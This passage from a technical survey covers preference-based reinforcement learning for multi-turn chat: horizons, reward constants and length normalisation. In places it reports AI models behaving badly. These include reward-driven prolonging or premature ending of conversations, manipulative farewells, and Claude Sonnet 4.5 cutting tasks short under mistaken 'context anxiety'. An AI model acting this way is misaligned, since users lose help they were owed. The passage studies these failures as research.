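4. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes trajectories with high rewards more likely, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

The reward of a trajectory depends on what else the policy currently does. Suppose there are three kinds of trajectory, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The policy produces A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. If a tie counts as half a win, A receives a reward of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.7. The policy therefore moves towards C. As C becomes more common, the reward for B rises, because B beats C. The latest policy may cycle among the three for a long time, but with a suitable update rule, the average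 of all the policies so far approaches an equal mixture of them.

Swamy and colleagues report that SPO handles noisy and circular preferences better than earlier methods, as well as preferences that depend on more than the current state and action. In SPO's training loop, the policy does not need to be given the time at which a run will end. The judge only needs completed runs, so the loop would also work for conversations that stop at unpredictable times if the judge had a sensible way to compare conversations of different lengths. In the setting Swamy and colleagues analyse, H is fixed, so all runs have the same length and this problem does not arise.

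SPO needs some kind of end, because a trajectory has no reward until the judge has compared it. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that because this signal comes late, SPO must spread one verdict over every step of the trajectory, which may lead it to evaluate policies incorrectly.

### Judging the last state or every turn

The problem is easier if the judge cares only about how the interaction ends. A user of a coding agent might look only at the finished program. For this case, Wang and colleagues run a separate learning algorithm in each of two copies of the environment. After H steps, the judge compares the two final states. The algorithm whose final state the judge prefers receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each algorithm gets this reward at its last decision and nothing at any earlier step.

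The reward for a given final state changes between episodes because the opponent is learning too. Existing algorithms can handle changing rewards, and Wang and colleagues show that two of them, playing against each other, find an approximate solution. They do so efficiently when there are few states.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) apply pairwise learning to conversations. The judge compares two full conversations and gives one verdict, because only a full conversation shows whether the assistant reached its objective. They reject asking for a preference between two replies at every turn as a naive extension of single-turn training. Comparing full conversations also remedies the bias against clarifying questions.

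Colaço Carr and colleagues classify the same method as one that compares final states. The two descriptions agree for a chat because its final state contains the whole transcript. They would differ for a robot, since its final position does not show the route it took.

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, return to a comparison at every turn, but they give the judge the history as well as the reply. If zₕ stands for everything up to and including the reply at turn h, their objective is to

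maximise over π the minimum over π′ of E[M(z₁, z₁′) + M(z₂, z₂′) + … + M(z_H, z_H′)]

Suppose the judge's margin at each turn of the toy problem is the difference in value between the two replies. Then an assistant that asks a question first loses the first turn by 1 to one that just answers, and wins each of the next three by 0.5. Over four turns it is 0.5 ahead, which matches the comparison of totals. Each judgement can consider only the current turn, as long as the sum includes enough later turns.

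This method no longer requires waiting until the end for feedback. If a user leaves after the third turn, the first three comparisons are still usable, although the fourth turn of the other run has no counterpart. But the sum still stops at H. Wu and colleagues' convergence proof also depends on H, because they bound the remaining error at each turn from 1 to H and then add the H bounds.

Shani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which the table leaves out.

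| Work | What the judge compares | Verdicts from two runs | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two runs from the same state to the end | One | Highest expected total reward |
| Chen and colleagues | Two complete histories | One | Beat or tie with every other policy |
| Wang and colleagues, pairwise method | Two complete histories, or two final states | One | Beat or tie with every other policy |
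| Swamy and colleagues | Two complete histories | One | Beat or tie with every other policy |
| Shani and colleagues | Two complete conversations | One | Beat or tie with every other policy |
| Wu and colleagues | The history and reply at each turn | H | Beat or tie with every other policy |

### How far the assumption reaches

Recent theory on regret has relaxed other assumptions but kept the fixed end. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies an algorithm that draws a plausible model of the problem at random and acts as if it were true. Every episode moves to the same final state after step H, and the algorithm estimates a separate value function for each step.

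Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drop the assumption of one consistent judge. Several sources label each comparison, and each source may depart from an ideal judge by a limited total amount. Shi and colleagues cite language model training as an example, where annotators disagree about what is helpful or how long a reply should be. Every episode still starts in the same state and lasts H steps, after which the sources compare the new run with one from a fixed reference policy.

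The assumption of a known end is accurate for some tasks. Training on single replies, for example, has H = 1, and Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note that the problem then reduces to a dueling bandit. The objection is to using a fixed H for conversations that continue.

It also applies less strongly to methods that first learn a reward. Wang and colleagues show why with an interface they build between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the judge's earlier verdicts roughly agree on it. If so, it returns a value without querying the judge. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the trajectory several times with one fixed trajectory, then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

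The same interface works when the judge compares single state-action pairs, and then the feedback doesn't require the interaction to end. H still appears in Wang and colleagues' theorems, but only because they plug in finite-horizon reinforcement-learning algorithms. In principle, a developer could use the learned reward with a planner that has no last step.

Some reward-based methods have no fixed end. Du and others built one in 2024 with a discounted model, and the 2026 paper by Liu, Kline and Wei, which objects to fixed episodes, also presents a method that learns from human feedback. Xu and colleagues note that the number of simulator steps their method needs grows at the same rate as the best possible number for discounted learning from known rewards, if H is set to 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to ten steps. This match in growth rates does not prove that their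 algorithm would work without a fixed end, because it still plans backwards from the last step.

So the criticism applies mainly to purely pairwise methods and to much of regret theory. Discounting needs a separate term for each turn, so that later terms can count for less. Learned rewards and the turn-by-turn margins of Wu and colleagues provide such terms. A single judgment comparing two complete histories does not, so the fixed end is harder to remove from the methods of Chen and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues.

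## Comparing interactions that are very long or of unequal length

Learned rewards and turn-by-turn margins give each turn a term, so a developer can add up the terms for a conversation of any length. But the sum may not be finite, and even when it is, the developer may not be able to recover it from the judge's verdicts. If conversations also differ in length, their ranking can depend on a number that the developer can't determine from the verdicts.

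### Totals that never settle

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the total rewards of two interactions to predict which one a rater will prefer. This difference is undefined when both totals are infinite. A natural fix is to subtract the rewards turn by turn and track the running sum of the differences.

This sometimes works in the toy problem, for example when one assistant asks its question at the first turn and another asks at the second. The early asker is 1 behind after the first turn, then 0.5 ahead after the second and every later turn. Both totals are infinite, but the model can predict that a judge would prefer the early asker 62 per cent of the time.

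The early asker's lead over an assistant that never asks is 0.5n − 1.5 after n turns. The lead grows without limit, so the early asker's predicted chance of winning approaches 1. That chance would also approach 1 if the lead grew by only 0.001 per turn, so over an endless conversation the preference model predicts the same outcome for a large advantage and for one that no user would notice.

Some running differences have no limit. Suppose one assistant's replies are worth 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another's are worth 0, 1, 0, 1. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd turn and level after every even turn, so the prediction alternates between 73 and 50 per cent forever. Most people would call this a tie because both assistants average 0.5 per turn, but comparing their totals doesn't give one. Preference margins alone don't solve this, because without H the sum of margins in Wu and colleagues'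 objective can also grow or oscillate.

Every real chat stops, so no real total is infinite. But a milder version of the problem appears after a few dozen turns.

### Verdicts that become too predictable

The judge prefers a conversation that is ahead by x with probability σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose one assistant is better than another by 0.1 at every turn.

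| Turns | Gap in total reward | Chance that the better one wins | 1/σ′(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

The last column uses σ′(x), the slope of the logistic curve, which equals σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Its reciprocal converts an error in the estimated probability into an error in the estimated gap. If the estimated probability is off by 0.000001, the estimated gap is off by about 0.000005 when the true gap is 1, and by about 0.02 when the true gap is 10.

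The same pattern appears in how often the worse conversation wins. With a gap of 1, it wins 27 times in 100, and with a gap of 2, it wins 12 times in 100, so a few dozen comparisons begin to separate the two cases. With a gap of 10, it wins once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 11, once in 60,000, so a developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons just to expect one such win.

Real judges are less consistent than this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. It assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability that a person chooses a given clip therefore never exceeds 95 per cent.

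This adjustment prevents one mistake from dominating the fit. Training minimises the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the verdicts. If a judge picks the worse of two conversations that are 20 points apart, that verdict adds 20 to the sum without the adjustment and about 3 with it. But the curve is just as flat at large gaps, so verdicts on such pairs still contain almost no information about how much better the winner was.

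### How the guarantees grow with length

Many guarantees for learning from comparisons include the largest value of 1/σ′(x) as a constant, usually written κ. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) treats writing a reply as a problem with H steps, one per token, and derives bounds that contain both κ and H. In each episode of its method, PbPO, an exploratory policy and the policy from the previous episode answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the verdicts almost as well as the best one does. For each candidate policy, it finds the smallest lead over the previous policy under any of these reward functions, then picks the candidate whose smallest lead is largest.

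Jia measures regret as lost reward, whereas *Human-in-the-loop* measures it as lost win probability. The limits below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. K is the number of episodes, and d is the number of features from which the algorithm computes a reward.

| Reward function scores | PbPO's regret is at most about | Any algorithm's regret can be at least about |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | κd√K | d√K |
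| Each step | κdH^(3/2)√K | dH√K |

Some growth with H is inevitable, because a longer interaction has more reward to lose. The number of comparisons is a more informative measure. With step-by-step rewards, about κ²d²H³/ε² comparisons are enough to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. If κ stayed fixed, doubling H would multiply this number by eight.

But κ can grow with H. Jia limits the size of each step's reward to B, so totals over H steps lie between −HB and HB, and two totals can differ by up to 2HB. With B = 0.05, the largest possible gap is 10 at 100 steps and 20 at 200 steps. This doubling multiplies H³ by eight and κ² by about 485 million, so their product grows by a factor of nearly four billion. Jia's theorems treat κ as a given constant, so this growth doesn't appear in them.

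These figures describe how many comparisons are enough in the worst case, not how many a developer would need in practice. The lower limits do not contain κ, so a better method might avoid it. The proof also assumes that each action determines the next state, which is true when an action is a token but not when it is a turn. Jia tests PbPO on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, where the model gives a single answer to each question, so the results provide little evidence about long interactions.

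Measuring regret as win probability avoids converting probabilities back into rewards, but it barely distinguishes between large gaps in reward. A policy that trails the best one by 10 in reward and one that trails it by 20 both lose almost every comparison, so each adds about the same amount to the regret.

### Comparing against a closer rival

For single replies, the exponential growth is avoidable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to comparisons against a weak opponent. Earlier guarantees for similar algorithms grew exponentially with R_max, the range of possible rewards.

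The choice of opponent affects how many comparisons a developer needs to tell two assistants apart. In a 23-turn conversation in the toy problem, an assistant that never asks earns 23, one that asks at the fifth turn earns 31, and one that asks at the first turn earns 33. Against the assistant that never asks, the late asker loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the early asker about once in 22,000, so it would take thousands of verdicts to tell the two askers apart. If the developer compares them with each other, the early asker wins 88 per cent of the time.

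The 2025 algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent as training proceeds:

1. The original model supplies one reply in each comparison.
2. The policy being trained supplies the other, and it improves until it wins almost as often as the best possible policy would against that opponent.
3. The improved policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.

Chen and colleagues prove that this works by relating lost reward to lost win probability. Let y* be the best reply, y the policy's reply and y′ the opponent's. If y scores at most 1 more than y′, then

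r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)]

The factor is now proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it. Each stage improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough to make it good. The total number of comparisons grows as the seventh power of R_max, so doubling R_max from 10 to 20 multiplies the total by 128. Exponential growth would multiply it by about 22,000.

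In experiments, the benefit was smaller than the theory might suggest. After three rounds of training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3 per cent on prompts like those used in training, compared with 72.4 per cent for iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that adjusts for reply length, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and iterative DPO scored 36.1.

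In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used DPO with either both replies from the current policy or one from the original model. The win rates after the third round were close, at 91.2 and 89.4 per cent respectively. They report that average reward improved much more when both replies came from the current policy, as the theory predicts. The table shows the opposite for the third round, but two of its entries appear to be swapped, since the main results give DPO almost the same win rate and the higher of the two rewards.

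Chen and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work. If their proof carried over to these conversations and each turn's reward had a range of 1, R_max would equal H, so doubling the length would still require 128 times as many comparisons. The condition that y leads y′ by at most 1 would also become stricter, since over 100 turns it allows an average lead of only 0.01 per turn.

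The exponential factor also remains in newer work on single replies. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) adopt the same measure of regret and encourage the policy to try replies unlike those in earlier comparisons. Their theoretical measure of uncertainty divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which can shrink exponentially as the range of rewards grows. In practice, they replace the theoretical value with an estimate from past data.

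### Making the totals smaller

A simpler idea is to divide each total by the number of turns. The gap between two assistants then stays at 0.1 whether they talk for 10 turns or 200. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) writes the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale β:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ((R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) / β)

A larger β makes verdicts less sensitive to differences in reward, and dividing totals by H has the same effect as setting β = H.

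Rescaling the totals makes large gaps between conversations easier to measure, but it also reduces the effect of each turn, which makes individual turns harder to measure. Suppose two conversations are equally good except that one contains a single reply that is worse by 1. With 10 turns, the judge prefers the better conversation 52.5 per cent of the time, and it takes about 400 verdicts to make the standard error as small as the difference from 50 per cent. With 100 turns, the judge prefers it 50.25 per cent of the time, and the same relative precision takes about 40,000 verdicts.

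The developer also can't choose the judges' noise scale. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, leave it out of their formulas because changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect. The important question is whether people become more certain as a small advantage accumulates over many turns. The robot and Atari experiments used clips of only one or two seconds, so their results don't show whether this happens in a conversation of 100 turns.

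### The constant that decides whether to stop

Adding a constant c to every turn's reward doesn't change the ranking of equally long conversations, so verdicts on them provide no information about c. When lengths differ, however, c can change the ranking, even if every total reward is small.

Suppose an assistant solves a user's problem in two turns worth 1 each, while another takes ten turns worth 0.1 each.

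| Added to each turn | Two turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

For conversations of n₁ and n₂ turns, the constant adds c(n₁ − n₂) to the difference. Here, any constant above 0.125 reverses the ranking, and an assistant trained on the resulting reward would get more of it by prolonging the conversation.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper from Knox's group, describes the same reversal in a task with a goal. It calls a task "variable-horizon" if trajectories of different lengths can start from at least one of its states. If the reward for each step is -1 until an agent reaches the goal, the best policy gets there quickly. If the reward for each step is +1 instead, the best policy avoids the goal forever. Comparisons of single steps can't distinguish these two reward functions.

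A detail of the software may determine the constant. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to have an average of zero, because the comparisons left their overall level undetermined. In the table above, the twelve turns have an average reward of 0.25. Subtracting it gives the short conversation a total of 1.5 and the long one a total of −1.5. The short one still wins, but the long one now scores worse than no conversation, even though each of its turns originally had a positive reward and no judge said that a mediocre turn was worse than none.

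Comparing conversations of unequal length could reveal the constant added to each turn's reward. With the original rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will prefer the two-turn conversation 73 per cent of the time. Adding 0.5 per turn lowers that prediction to 5 per cent. But this works only if judges compare total rewards. If they prefer long conversations because they look thorough, or short ones because they are quicker to read, the fitted constant will include that preference too.

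Comparing alternative replies to the same message leaves even more of the reward undetermined. A developer can add a different amount to the reward for each conversation state without changing any such comparison. In the toy problem, these comparisons can show that answering an unclear request scores 1 above asking, but not that a later, informed answer is worth 1.5, because "answer" is the only action once the user's wishes are clear. A reward model fitted to these comparisons could therefore predict all of them correctly and still be wrong about whether asking is better overall.

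### Why the constant is harmless when nothing ends

If every interaction continues forever, all trajectories have the same number of turns at any given time. After n turns, the constant c has added nc to each total, so the difference between totals is unchanged. In the toy problem, the early asker still leads the assistant that never asks by 0.5n − 1.5. Long-run averages all rise by c, so their order stays the same. Discounting doesn't change this, because it weights the constant equally for both trajectories. Preference margins avoid the issue because a constant added to both sides of a comparison cancels.

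This holds only when the same constant is added on every turn. Adding an amount that depends on the state can still change the best policy, because the policy affects which states occur.

A developer can also extend an interaction that stops by using the zero-reward "finished" state described earlier (an *absorbing state*). The two-turn conversation then becomes 2 followed by endless zeros. This allows comparisons with longer conversations, but it assumes that being finished is worth zero. The constant again matters if the developer adds it to the conversation's turns but not to the finished state. The developer can determine the constant only if the training comparisons include the finished state.

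Knox and colleagues tested this with a different theory of how people judge. They suppose that people consider how far each decision falls short of the best available one, rather than adding up rewards. This quantity, the *optimal advantage*, is zero for the best action in any state and negative for all others. If people judge this way, a developer who assumes that they judge by total reward will learn an estimate of the advantage and mistake it for a reward.

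The mistake does no harm if the estimate is perfect. The highest possible score in each state is then zero, so a policy that maximises the total also picks the best action at every step. But the estimate may be wrong by a constant, in which case the agent's behaviour depends on *loops*, which are stretches of a trajectory that begin and end in the same state. If a loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever for infinite reward, so it maximises its reward by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should continue.

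A chat has no literal loops because its transcript never returns to an earlier state. Knox and colleagues note that, in tasks that involve chance, the corresponding quantity is the highest long-run average reward a policy can achieve. An assistant that can keep earning a positive average reward would therefore have the same incentive to continue.

The experiment used 30 small grid worlds, with simulated judges comparing trajectories three steps long. One version discarded any trajectory that ended before its third step. The other kept these trajectories and filled the remaining steps with the finished state. According to the main text, adding the finished state made a large difference when the agent treated the estimate as a reward, and no noticeable difference when it chose the highest-scoring action at each step. The graph's caption attributes the improvement to choosing the highest-scoring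 action, but the main text fits the mathematics better, because adding the same constant to every action's score can't change which action scores highest.

Adding the finished state moved the highest score in each state closer to zero but not all the way, so the agents still had some bias towards finishing or continuing. In 1,080 further runs, the loop totals were a good predictor of where the two methods would perform differently. These were small simulated tasks whose judges followed the theory exactly, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large the bias is in a language model.

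Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn makes all these constants irrelevant, even those that differ between states. Knox and colleagues point out that common methods for training chat models effectively do this already, because they treat each turn as a separate problem. But this leads to good conversations only if the judge's preferences account for later turns, so the judge has to estimate the horizon that the developer no longer specifies. In the toy problem, the judge would have to know that asking is better with four turns left and worse with two.

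### Why early experiments removed variable endings

Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with the constant may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length. They cite the example of Christiano and colleagues, who give a different reason, that endings reveal information about the task. An episode normally ends when a simulated robot falls over. If the learned reward is usually positive, a robot that falls loses the reward from the remaining steps, so it can learn to stay upright before anyone has expressed a preference for that.

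Both explanations involve the same mechanism. When a fall ends the episode, the robot is encouraged to stay upright if the reward per step is positive and to fall if it is negative. The apparent information about the task is therefore partly an effect of the undetermined constant.

Christiano and colleagues removed variable episode endings in two ways. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode but incurred a penalty, which the agent had to learn from feedback. In the Atari games, they still restarted the game after it ended but didn't signal this to the agent, which made the game one continuous episode for the agent. Both changes prevent the agent from gaining or losing reward by ending an episode early.

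Neither change is easy to apply to a chat. A developer can keep a simulated robot running after it falls but can't make a user stay. A penalty for ending also makes sense only if ending is a bad sign. It is for a robot that should walk and falls over, but a user may leave a chat because the answer was good or because it was useless. Penalising every departure would reward the kind of manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

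### Replies with no fixed length

The same problems occur inside a single reply. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, points out that a language model can assign some probability to text that never ends. That probability can be substantial, even though no computer will ever produce such a text. For example, if the chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on, the chance of never stopping is one half.

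Endless replies matter for DPO because its derivation starts from a formula for the best policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Malladi notes that Z(x) may not exist unless the developer limits the length of replies or assumes that reward decreases with length. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping at each token, so its replies average 300 tokens. If λ = 1 and each token adds 0.004 to the reward, longer replies gain reward faster than they lose probability, and the sum is infinite. A length limit makes the sum finite, but replies near the limit may then account for most of it.

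Reward that grows with length is a realistic concern. Malladi cites earlier work finding that, for some models, the learned reward rises roughly in proportion to the length of a reply. In the SE-POPO experiments, the starting model's replies on AlpacaEval averaged 1,182 in length. After three rounds of training, the average rose to 2,257 with DPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the increase doesn't prove that the judge rewarded length for its own sake. Chen and colleagues attribute part of SE-POPO's increase to the term that encourages exploration.

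*Length normalisation* divides a reply's score by its number of tokens. Malladi starts from the assumption that a model acting as judge gives a reply a score equal to its length multiplied by its underlying quality. Dividing by length then recovers the quality. The training objective compares the average log-probability per token in the preferred reply with that in the rejected one:

maximise log σ(log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|)

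Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and |y| is the number of tokens. The SimPO method uses an objective of this type. Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and acknowledges working backwards from the result, so the derivation explains why normalisation might help but doesn't prove that it is the right correction.

Dividing by length also fixes the problem in the earlier example with turns. The two-turn conversation averages 1 and the ten-turn one averages 0.1, and adding the same constant to every turn's reward can't change which average is higher. If each turn's reward is bounded, the average stays bounded however long the conversation becomes.

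But the average per turn does not measure how much value the user received in total. A conversation with one turn worth 1 scores higher than a conversation with ten turns worth 0.9 each, although the second provides nine times as much value. An assistant trained on this average would be rewarded for ending the conversation after its best reply, even if the user still needed help.

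## Policies that need to know the time remaining or the whole history

Even if a developer has solved these measurement problems and knows the right reward for every turn, the assistant can still act badly. This is because in a problem with a fixed end, the best action may depend on how many turns are left and on what the assistant did earlier, and the assistant may not be able to infer either from the user's latest message.

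### Working backwards from the last turn

The name for planning back from the last turn, as Xu and colleagues' first algorithm does, is *backward induction*. Let V_h(s) be the highest expected total reward available from state s with h turns left. With no turns left it is zero, and otherwise

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + E[V_{h−1}(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. The calculation produces a separate rule for every h.

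In the toy problem, answering throughout yields h and asking first yields 1.5(h − 1), so asking is better only when h is greater than 3, as before. Each plain answer before the question lowers the total by 0.5 compared with asking at once, so the assistant should ask immediately or not at all.

A model that can't see h can't follow this rule. This matters when conversations differ in length, or when a user changes the subject late in a conversation and their wishes become unclear again. If every conversation were the same length, the developer could work out the answer once and train the model always to ask or never to ask.

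To put a price on the missing number, suppose that 80 per cent of conversations last two turns and 20 per cent last ten.

| What the assistant knows | Best plan | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| The length of each conversation | Ask at once, but only in long ones | 4.3 |
| How many turns have passed | Ask at the third turn | 4.1 |
| Only whether the user's wishes are clear | Always ask | 3.9 |

A policy that counts past turns can recover half of the loss, because a user who sends a third message must be in a long conversation. The other half depends on the future, so remembering more of the past can't recover it.

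### Hiding the clock from a learning agent

Standard test tasks stopped after a set number of steps, but researchers routinely left the number of steps remaining out of the agent's input. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* how this omission distorts learning.

Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to the second, for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. If a run lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by always staying, for a total of 0.

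An agent that can't observe the time remaining also learns inaccurate value estimates. In another example, an agent moves around a small grid for at most three steps. Reaching one corner earns a reward of 50, reaching another earns 20, and each move subtracts 1. From a cell two moves from the larger reward, heading for it is worth about 47.5 after discounting if two or three steps are left. With one step left, the agent can't reach it, and the best choice is to stay, which is worth 0. An agent that can't observe the time has a single estimate for both situations, about 31 by the formula that Pardo and colleagues derive, which is wrong in either case. It learns to head for the nearest reward even when it has no time to get there.

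Adding the remaining time to the input removed this confusion. It also improved PPO on several of 19 simulated control tasks, especially without a discount. A one-legged robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some extra distance. This is the right solution if the task ends there, but a robot that has to keep hopping would fall over if it did the same.

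For tasks that continue, Pardo and colleagues identify a different mistake, which is to treat truncation as a true end. Many algorithms update the value of a state towards the target

r + γV(s′)

Nothing follows a true end, so the target there is r alone. If the software also uses r alone when a run hits a time limit, it treats everything after the limit as worth zero. Pardo and colleagues instead keep the second term whenever only the limit stopped the run, a method they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. With it, the hopping robot trained on runs of just 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million.

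The toy problem shows the same distortion. If a developer cuts training conversations at two turns and treats the cut as the end, asking earns 1.5 and answering earns 2, so the assistant learns not to ask. If the target includes the value of the state at the cut, the assistant gets credit for having learned what the user wants.

For tasks where the agent should reach a goal as fast as possible, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends treating the time limit as a training setting that a learning system can adjust, since the limit isn't part of the task but affects how often an untrained agent happens to reach the goal.

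These experiments used grids and simulated robots, where the developer knew the time left. A chat transcript shows only the turns used.

### How language models behave near an expected end

Some language models now receive partial information about the time remaining. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives an update on its token use after each tool call. The update shows how full the context window is, which is of little use for predicting when the user will leave. It still provides some evidence of how models behave when their input suggests that the end is near.

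Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave the first detailed account in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). It found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it appeared to expect its context window to run out, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety", a label that need not imply any feeling. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop it from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Switching on a million-token window but using no more than 200,000 tokens also worked.

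That trick changed the apparent horizon but not the usable space, so the model's behaviour seems to have depended on the apparent horizon. A finite-horizon policy with the wrong h would fail similarly. In the toy problem, an assistant that always expects two more turns never asks its question, and it earns 10 over ten turns instead of 13.5.

Cognition published no measurements of the effect, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely near its context limit. Summarising the earlier work in place wasn't enough to fix this, so Anthropic had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a handoff note.

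*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour in six reasoning models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A panel of language models searched the solvers' reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. When such statements appeared, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks, and correct answers were 54 per cent longer.

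Giving up in this way accounted for 73 per cent of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent of those by DeepSeek R1, but only 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Igbinedion and colleagues state that every puzzle fitted well within the models' limits, but the hardest took 4,095 moves, so a concern about length wasn't unreasonable.

They attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. Models that complained overestimated their token use by 24 per cent, and the others underestimated it by 19 per cent. But the models gave these estimates after they had finished, so the figures don't show that poor estimates preceded the behaviour. A model that is already failing at the task may also be more likely to complain about length, in which case the complaint is a symptom of the failure.

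A training experiment gives better evidence that the habit itself matters. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter open model on correct solutions without such complaints, all from puzzles with an even number of disks. On five-disk puzzles, the rate of complaints fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. When they instead trained the model on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, accuracy fell to 47 per cent. If each score covers 30 puzzles, as the test set's design suggests, the first version solved only two more puzzles than the original model but eleven more than the second version.

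Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested four newer models against a real limit. Each model received a live reading of context use, a tool for replacing old events with a summary, and a warning when space was nearly gone. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually reacted to the first warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized and continued.

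Finishing can be the right choice when space really is short, just as answering is right on the last turn of the toy problem. In the document-research test, however, Opus scored lower at small budgets than it did when the software made the summaries automatically. Opus may have answered too early in some cases, and it may also have lost information when the software deleted old events to stay within the budget.

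The timing also depended heavily on the prompt. When told to consider summarising only once the context was 85 per cent full, Kimi first summarised at a median of 84 per cent of a 128,000-token budget. Without that instruction, it started at 29 per cent. Removing the instruction also left Kimi and DeepSeek about 8 points below the automatic method at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The benchmarks were small, with 90 questions in one and 22 competitions in the other, so the shift in timing is better supported than the difference in scores.

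Nobody has shown that training with a fixed horizon causes any of this. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi may have learned to save tokens because it was penalised for overly long runs, but they don't test the idea and call for more work on training. The evidence does show that expecting an end can change a model's behaviour even when the expectation is wrong, so giving a chat model a rough guess at the turns remaining could do harm as well as good.

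### When a clock is not enough

With an ordinary reward, a policy needs to know only the current state and the number of turns left, because V_h depends on these and not on how the agent reached that state. When a judge compares whole trajectories, this information is no longer enough.

Call a policy *memoryless* if it chooses from the current state, perhaps with the step number, but not from anything earlier. Now consider an assistant that replies to two messages, each time in one of three writing styles, R, P or S. The second message is the same whatever the first reply was, and the state contains only the latest message. The judge compares the two-reply trajectories as follows:

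- PP beats RR, SS beats PP, and RR beats SS.
- Any trajectory with two different styles loses to RR, PP and SS.
- Two trajectories that both mix styles tie.

This is rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for inconsistency. A certain win has a preference margin of 0.5.

At the equilibrium, the assistant picks a style at random for the first reply and repeats it in the second. It is equally likely to win, lose or tie against any rival that also uses one style for both replies, and it always beats a rival that switches styles. No rival can therefore beat it on average, but the assistant has to remember its first choice.

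Suppose a memoryless policy uses the three styles with probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S in the first reply, and q_R, q_P and q_S in the second. The chance that the styles match is

m = p_R q_R + p_P q_P + p_S q_S

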